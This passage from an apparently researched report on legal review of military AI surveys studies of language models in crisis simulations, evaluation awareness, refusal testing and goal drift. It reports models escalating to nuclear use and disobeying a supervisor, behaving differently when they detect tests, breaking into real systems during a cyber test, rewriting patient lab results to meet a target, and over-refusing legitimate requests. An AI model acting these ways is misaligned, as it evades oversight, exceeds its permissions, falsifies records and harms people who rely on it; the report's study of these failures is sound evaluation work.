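One of their scenarios shows how sorting behavior into classes can fail. A planning agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as "unit reassignment" and test only one, which might be the harmless one.

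Another scenario concerns composability. Three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same operation. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timelines for the same forces. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict. Testing them together can also be inconclusive. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

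Their conclusion is that test results for agents may satisfy the required process without justifying the step from "it behaved this way in tests" to "it will behave this way in the field". They think that testers can still support ten narrower claims, provided that the methods mature. Three concern how well testers can specify the system:

- the agent is trustworthy for a defined role in a defined context;
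- testers can recognize an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable;
- software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out.

Another three concern stability. The most useful to a reviewer is that testers can measure the normal variation between runs and distinguish it from a real change in behavior. The other two are that testers can trace such a change to its cause and that they can correct it in time. The last four, which apply to teams of agents, are that testers can confirm the behavior of the whole team, observe the messages between its members, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

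Several of these claims suit a legal review. For example, a reviewer could approve an agent on the condition that it proposes supply routes but not targets. The rule-checking claim is also useful because engineers can state some rules exactly. They may be able to show, for instance, that no strike request leaves the system without an officer's approval code. The same method can't show that the agent follows the commander's intent, because nobody can write that intent as a precise rule.

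Richard and colleagues borrow the idea of defining the role and context from self-driving cars, whose makers list the weather, road types and speeds each car is designed for. They acknowledge that a military operation is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy is trying to change it.

The study is better evidence of a gap in published methods than of danger in any fielded system. It infers most of the strain it reports from descriptions of the methods and agents, without running tests. It had no access to classified programs and recruited its interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the newer methods it recommends exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

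### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models directly in simulated military crises since 2024. In a study by Rivera and colleagues (described in Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025), each of five models played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model whose developers had not trained it further on human ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that the violent and nuclear actions were rare outliers.

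*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) let models answer in their own words and used software to score how much the meaning differed between answers. It found that some models were significantly less consistent than others, and that rewording the prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

In 2025, a team led by Benjamin Jensen of CSIS tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. According to Elbaum and Panter, the models varied widely and were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. That year, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

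Elbaum and Panter were less alarmed and tried to show that users could control the escalation. They repeated part of the 2024 wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs per setting. The average escalation score was 6.37 with the original settings. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, reduced the score to 3.33. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score to 2.76, 57% lower than with the original settings. The model still escalated over the 14 days, but by less.

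Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words more than halved the score, and the researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging for users, but it also means that a reviewer cannot assess the model apart from its settings. Deleting the instruction later could undo the basis for an approval.

Two studies from 2026 used much more capable models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender.

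For a reviewer, Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored each move on a scale whose top value, 1,000, was all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline, which means nuclear posturing without use, and 900 in games with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have called the model restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different storylines, so he can't fully separate their effects. Some of the escalation was also accidental, because the simulation was designed to occasionally replace a move with a more aggressive one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, it had chosen a lower option.

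*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. Because answers to the same scenario resemble each other, the researchers took the cautious approach of treating the 151 scenarios as the units of analysis.

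In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Answers also varied between runs. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In the 2025 study, by contrast, models had been most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. The two studies used different models and measured different things, but the contrast is a reason not to treat any such pattern as a fixed trait of language models.

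Consistent answers did not guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72% of crisis prompts, the highest rate of any model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

That 1.9% is far below the 95% in Payne's study, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a rate per question and the second is a rate per game. A game in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns and had two players, so it involved about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in almost half the games. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the models, scenarios and format, since a player in a long game must respond to an opponent who may be winning. A low rate per question can therefore be poor evidence of how a system will behave when it makes many linked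 decisions.

### What a reviewer can learn from these simulations

Simulations are good at disproving claims that a model's behavior is stable. For example, a single well-designed experiment can disprove a supplier's claim that its model gives the same advice whoever is asking. Simulations also help a reviewer decide what to vary. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the options, changing the country, and checking whether the list of options leaves out answers the model would prefer. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models picked it 19% of the time.

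These results are much weaker evidence of how often a fielded system will fail. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human experts for comparison, so they can't say whether 8% is too high. They tested particular versions of each model, in English, without the documents and tools that a military user would connect. They say that anyone who deploys such a system should test it separately. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tested, are no longer their developers' leading models.

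Whether a model tends to escalate is also a separate question from whether its recommendations comply with IHL. Recommending conventional force in a crisis may be strategically reckless but still comply with IHL if the resulting attack follows the targeting rules. A model that never escalates could still rank a school above a barracks in a target list. None of the studies described here measured compliance with distinction or proportionality.

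A reviewer could adapt the method, though. For a model that ranks buildings as possible targets, testers could prepare files that include a hospital. They could then change the order of the reports, add a deadline, and swap the names of the countries, counting how often the hospital moves up the list. This would measure a legally relevant disposition, and testers would know the correct answer.

### Do models behave the same way outside tests?

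All of this evidence depends on a system behaving in the field as it does under test. A language model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result. An image classifier in a drone has no comparable ability, so the problem mainly affects language models and the agents built on them.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent measurement, asked 37 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whether each of a set of conversations came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than guessing. The best scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in earlier research.

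Much of this skill came from recognizing the format of a test. When the researchers mixed up style and purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score dropped to 0.622, and several of the stronger models did no better than guessing. This is partly good news for testers, who can make their tests look more like ordinary work. But the models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion weights, and larger models tend to be better at telling tests from real requests.

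A model's ability to recognize a test matters to a reviewer only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests in several versions. On average, the models complied about 5 to 6 percentage points less often when told that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less resistant to this kind of framing, but that was the only significant link among the 15 the researchers checked between their measures. They conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

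*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognize the test. It also cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. A reviewer can't assume that every such remark invalidates a result, but to rule out that one does, the reviewer has to compare the model's behavior with and without the cues that suggest a test.

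### Models that treated real systems as a test

Evaluators usually worry that a model will notice a test and behave better than it would in the field. Something like the opposite problem arose in 2026, when several models appeared to mistake real systems for part of a test. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests, built by an outside company, required a model to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected.

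In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers download most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third, which Anthropic had not released, eventually realized that its surroundings were real and stopped.

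*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, described the first three cases as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

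A military reviewer would worry about a system that tends to trust its briefing over the evidence. Suppose a planning agent reads in its instructions that civilians have left a district, then receives a new report of children at a bus stop there. Dismissing the report as an error would undermine the duty to verify targets. Testers could plant such contradictions and record whether the agent raises them.

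The incidents also show how hard it is to test for the problem afterward. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. But the newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test can't show whether the 30% reflects recklessness or a correct reading of the situation.

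Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It now runs such tests, but says that building evaluations representative of a model's behavior in use is an open research problem.

The low number of incidents does not show that the failure rate is low. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four, but the rule of three must be applied to the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Only 9.2 million transcripts showed even preliminary signs of internet access, and fewer still would have involved a model with instructions to attack something. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, and the company thinks such behavior is unlikely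 in ordinary use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's behavior can mislead, a reviewer might hope to read its tendencies from its internal workings, an approach researchers call *interpretability*. One common tool is the probe, a simple program that learns to recognize a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. Another is steering, in which researchers change those numbers and check whether the model's behavior changes.

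These methods can detect things that a model's answers do not show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models and found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six. Even when Nayan and colleagues reworded the prompts so heavily that the models' own answers were worse than guessing, probes could still tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A developer could use this technique to check whether a good test result depends on the model detecting the test.

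Probes can also be wrong. Nayan and colleagues cite work showing that a standard probe for test recognition mostly responds to the prompt's format. A probe for hostile intent or for doubt about a target could have the same flaw, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it. The results can also be weak. Anthropic has full access to its own models, but its interpretability work on Mythos 5 only "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

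For now, interpretability is most useful as a second source of evidence on a narrow question, such as whether a model distinguishes an exercise from a real operation. It requires access to the model's internals, which a state may not have if it buys AI as a hosted service. It also provides much less explanation than the ICRC's standard calls for. A probe can indicate that a model represents a building as a hospital, but it does not explain why the model then placed that building on a target list.

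## Can a review establish when a system will refuse?

People use "refusal" to mean several different things, and testing is the right way to check only some of them. Refusal looks easier to test than most learned behavior because a tester can give the system an order and see whether it complies.

### Four kinds of refusal

A *trained tendency* to decline comes from the examples and feedback a developer used in training. The developer can document what it wanted the model to decline, but only tests can establish what the model actually declines.

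A *hard-coded limit* is an explicit rule that programmers write into the software. A drone's software might block any strike outside a set of map coordinates, regardless of its recognition model's output. An engineer can read the rule and tell the reviewer exactly what it forbids. Tests are still necessary to check that the rule works when, for example, jamming gives the drone a false position.

A *contractual restriction* is a customer's promise not to use a product in certain ways. The reviewer can learn its terms by reading the contract but not by testing the model, because the model may readily do what the contract forbids.

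*Failure to obey a stop command* means the system continues a task after a person has told it to stop. Design documents can show that a stop function exists, but only tests can show how often and how quickly it works. This failure has the most direct legal consequences, because attackers have a duty to cancel or suspend some attacks.

A single product can combine several kinds of refusal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards, which record a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. The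 court described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it with technology and cannot directly see how the military uses the model.

A reviewer also needs to know which version of a system the armed forces will use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

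### Requests that would violate IHL

The most direct evidence on how models respond to unlawful requests comes from an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes. They gave eight language models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. Some refusals were terse, while others cited the rule that the request would break.

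*The Law-Following AI Framework* treats this as evidence that models can recognize overtly unlawful requests, but calls the ability "brittle". Overt requests are the easiest to recognize. An order to strike a warehouse may become unlawful once families move in, though its wording stays the same. A model can refuse it on legal grounds only if it has a report about the families and connects that report to the order. A high score can also result from excessive caution, since a model that refused every question about warfare would get 100%. The models tested are also several generations old.

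Another experiment suggests that a model's refusals do not always follow from its judgment. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people evade rules that did not deserve compliance, for example because they were deeply unjust or came from an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they addressed the problem with the rule but still declined to help.

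These were not military orders, but the result shows why a reviewer should not treat a correct refusal as proof of sound legal reasoning. A model might refuse to help shell a hospital because it reacts to the words "shell" and "hospital". It might then refuse to help evacuate a hospital that the enemy is shelling. To tell whether a model is reacting to the words or assessing lawfulness, testers need pairs of requests that use similar words but differ in whether they are lawful.

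### Legitimate military requests

Estimates of how often models refuse legitimate military requests range from almost never to almost always, depending on the test. The low estimates come from *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. In one question, the model has to identify what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions.

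The researchers tested 21 models, whose average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%. Refusals were rare but tended to occur on high-consequence subjects, such as whom forces may engage and how they must handle detainees. Terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some refusals. The researchers had screened the questions to avoid violent content, which probably reduced refusals. Answering a question about a rule is also different from responding to an order, so a model could choose the right answer on proportionality and still help plan a disproportionate strike.

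*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found far more refusals. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic and common queries that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. Among 31 public models, outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Models also deflected up to 21.3% of the queries by giving a generic answer or changing the subject.

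The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models, and they argue that such models should never refuse. They also report that one of the company's own models refused 96.7% of the queries. The queries they chose make the percentages too high to use as an estimate for everyday military work. Veterans, not lawyers, judged which queries were legitimate.

Refusal rates in the two tests depended heavily on the questions. GPT-5 Mini answered about 94% of the *ARMOR 2025* questions correctly, so it cannot have refused many of them, but it refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries. DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest of the veterans' queries among the public models, but it refused questions in nine of the 12 *ARMOR 2025* categories. A model's settings also affect its refusal rate. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' queries with its reasoning mode off and 83.3% with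 it on. A supplier's claim that its model "refuses 2% of lawful requests" therefore means little unless the reviewer can see the requests and knows the settings.

Refusals also have to be counted carefully. FitzGerald and colleagues searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", then had another language model classify the answers that contained one. Used alone, the second model often labeled complete answers as refusals or deflections, typically because the content triggered its own safety training. Some replies were blank, including 12.8% of those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers think the blanks came from separate filters, which a supplier could remove for a military customer more easily than it could change the model's trained behavior.

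Computer security provides a less selective sample. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. The pattern persisted even when users said they were authorized. The rates may not carry over to military planning, but military vocabulary could well have a similar effect.

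### When most refusals are mistakes

A system that refuses most unlawful orders can still be mistaken in most of its refusals. Suppose officers give a planning system 1,000 orders, of which 50 are unlawful, and it refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. It makes 45 correct refusals and 19 mistaken ones, so about 70% of its refusals are correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 orders are unlawful, the same system makes on average 4.5 correct refusals and 19.9 mistaken ones, so only about 18% are correct.

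In general, the share of refusals that are warranted is us / (us + (1 − u)f), where u is the share of orders that are unlawful, s is the refusal rate for unlawful orders, and f is the refusal rate for lawful ones. Testers can estimate s and f, but u depends on the armed forces that use the system. A test set will usually contain a much larger share of unlawful orders than real operations do. If testers used 500 orders of each kind, about 98% of this system's refusals would be warranted, but the percentage could be much lower in the field.

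Officers who find that four out of five refusals are mistaken will probably start to override them. If they overrode half of all refusals without checking, the system would stop 45% of unlawful orders instead of 90%. Mistaken refusals can also do harm directly, since one of the 19 lawful orders might be a request to support soldiers under fire.

Even if the system refused all five unlawful orders, the share of its refusals that were warranted would rise only from 18% to about 20%. Reducing mistaken refusals from 2% to 0.2% of lawful orders would raise that share to 69%. A reviewer should therefore examine how the system responds to lawful orders in testing as closely as how it responds to unlawful ones. By the rule of three, engineers would need to test about 1,500 lawful orders without a refusal to support a claim that the rate of mistaken refusals is below 0.2%.

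The absence of a refusal also does not show that an order is lawful. In the first example, the system carries out 936 orders, five of them unlawful. Those five will probably look lawful on their face, because the system is most likely to miss orders of that kind. A force that drops human checks because it trusts the system to refuse would therefore lose them for the orders where they are most valuable. A reviewer could reasonably approve using refusals to prompt a second look, with a lawyer or senior officer deciding what happens next.

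### Refusals in unfamiliar situations

All of these calculations assume that the refusal rates stay the same in use. That depends on how well training generalizes, meaning how far its effects extend beyond situations like those in training. Researchers at Anthropic have published both encouraging and discouraging evidence on this.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. Its misbehavior on that test fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases that resembled the test was less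 useful, because it improved the model's score on the test but not its results in separate audits.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in showing that its training works. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training improved behavior only on the test that the training targeted.

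A supplier that knows which prompts a reviewer will use can train the model on similar ones, deliberately or not. The finding about training on similar cases suggests that the model might then refuse all 322 unlawful requests in a published set without becoming any safer in the field. The reviewer should therefore keep some test orders secret and make sure they differ from published ones in setting, format and vocabulary. Even then, a model that detects the test may refuse more readily than it would in use.

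After the test, further training can also weaken refusals, even when that is not its purpose, and so can changes in how users word a request. A test result therefore applies only to the version and settings the engineers tested.

The tests should also cover the whole system. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model from the agent built around it, and both from the deployed system of agents and people. A model that refuses an unlawful order in a chat window might receive only part of that order in a larger system. For example, if one component chose the target and another only scheduled the aircraft, the scheduling model would have nothing obviously unlawful to refuse.

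### The Department of War and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic fought publicly over limits on the military use of Claude. Most of the argument concerned a contractual restriction, not the model's trained tendency to refuse. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Department's work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

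In fall 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

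The Department relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one of them. The court held that this statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about contract terms, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism.

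On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The judges held, two to one, that the law covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works so as to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts and does not reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

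That exclusion remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

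The courts also disagreed about how much the Department should worry about Claude's future behavior. Judge Katsas said at a hearing in May that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic cannot access or change a model the Department has already deployed. But the D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

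The district court gave more weight to testing. The Department and its cloud providers evaluate every new Claude model before operational use, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic does not supervise these evaluations. The court noted that the Department had not explained in its record why the evaluations would fail to detect hidden biases.

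Such tests could detect a general change in refusals. If the refusal rate for lawful orders rose from 2% to 10% in a new version, 300 test orders would produce about 30 refusals instead of six. The tests would probably miss a refusal that occurred only in one rare situation, and such hidden behavior was part of what the Department feared from a deliberately altered model. However, the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so this limit of testing applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

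### Who should decide what a military model declines?

The Department's main argument is about who should have authority over military operations. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over them, and that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to technology executives. On this view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and a company should not add its own limits.

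The Department also argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might object during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar argument about "operational uncertainty" when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. It noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department he had no objection to the operation Michael cited.

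Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He based Anthropic's limits partly on what the company knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

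The Department is right that a supplier cannot have the final say on whether a military use is lawful, because the state is responsible for that judgment. But a seller's warning that its product is unreliable deserves more weight than an assurance that it works, because the warning may cost the seller business. Anthropic had some self-interest in giving its warning, since its reputation rests partly on safety, but the Department could have tested the claim.

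A contract that permits "all lawful uses" does not specify which uses are lawful. If the Department wanted Claude to select targets without human approval, the legality of that use would depend partly on how reliably Claude distinguished soldiers from civilians where forces planned to use it. A weapons review could examine that question, but it could not resolve the argument over surveillance of Americans, which concerns domestic law and policy, or Anthropic's objections based on its values.

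No weapons review appears to have been part of the public dispute. The district court's account of the facts describes security checks and behavioral evaluations but does not mention a legal review of Claude as a weapon or as part of one. The Department may have conducted one in secret, or may have considered one unnecessary under its narrow policy on what needs review. The courts had to decide whether the government could exclude a supplier, so neither needed to decide whether forces could lawfully use Claude to select targets.

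## Can a review deal with goal drift and with behavior that changes after approval?

A reviewer approves a system using tests that ended before it entered service. Its behavior can change afterward in three ways:

- *Drift within one mission:* goal drift occurs while the system runs, although nobody has altered it.
- *Memory and learning in use:* notes from earlier tasks, or continued training in the field, change how the system acts later.
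- *A new version:* the developer replaces the model with a retrained one.

Only a new version is a declared change, which engineers record and would normally follow with new tests. Goal drift and memory each undermine one of the assumptions that Richard and colleagues identified in military testing. Drift means the objective does not stay fixed, and memory can change an agent's behavior and make its test results outdated while its version number stays the same.

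### Experiments on goal drift

In an early measurement of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers then sent the models news reports and emails that favored the other goal, without ordering a change. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how far the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal fell below its level in a run without pressure.

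When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only one nearly eliminated the drift.

The models did worse when they had to change goals. In another version, they had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models drifted more through inaction than through action, because they kept stocks that they should have sold. A military planning agent might similarly add the right new targets to a strike list but fail to remove old ones that the commander's latest order excludes, which a tester who checked only the additions would miss.

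Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to find out where newer models still fail. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted. Across the experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently.

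Military staffs hand over unfinished work at every change of shift. A reviewer who has only seen tests where a planning agent starts from scratch does not know how it will behave when it inherits a flawed plan.

A system can also fail by sticking to its original goal. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the instructions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A system that did this in the field would keep following its old orders after a commander changed them.

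### Keeping the goal but breaking the rules

An agent can also keep its goal but abandon the limits on how to pursue it. This is not strictly goal drift, but it may matter more to a legal reviewer, because IHL consists largely of limits on how forces pursue their goals.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models under pressure to meet a performance target in 40 scenarios. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. In results updated in 2026, violation rates for 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs.

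Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when they analyzed data for a journal article, but in only 4.5% when they did nearly the same task for a grant renewal. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, each model that had broken the rules rated between 61% and 96% of its violations as unethical. A model that can explain the law correctly may therefore still break it under pressure.

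Other AI models scored these runs without human checks, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates of failure in real use. They calculate that even with a perfect score on 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's true failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 8.8%.

Where a rule appears also affects whether models follow it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, with nobody available to approve an exception. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document. When the researchers told the agents to keep going until they finished, and sent them back to work if they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Ignorance of the rule was rarely the cause, since in 98.3% of the document-rule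 violations under this pressure, the agent had opened the document containing it before first using a work tool. Violation rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%.

Reviewers usually put their conditions in documents, such as rules of engagement or operating procedures. An agent could read in one of these documents that it must not propose targets within 500 meters of a hospital, and still propose one to complete its list. Repeating the condition in the agent's direct instructions would probably help. A hard-coded check that blocks such proposals would not depend on the agent following instructions.

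### Small chances over a long mission

A small tendency to depart from the objective can become a large risk over a long mission. If an agent departs with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

The steps in a real mission are seldom independent. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that models drift partly because they copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, so one departure could make others more likely. If departures still averaged 0.1% of steps but came in runs of ten, only about 10% of 1,000-step missions would contain any, and each of those would contain about ten.

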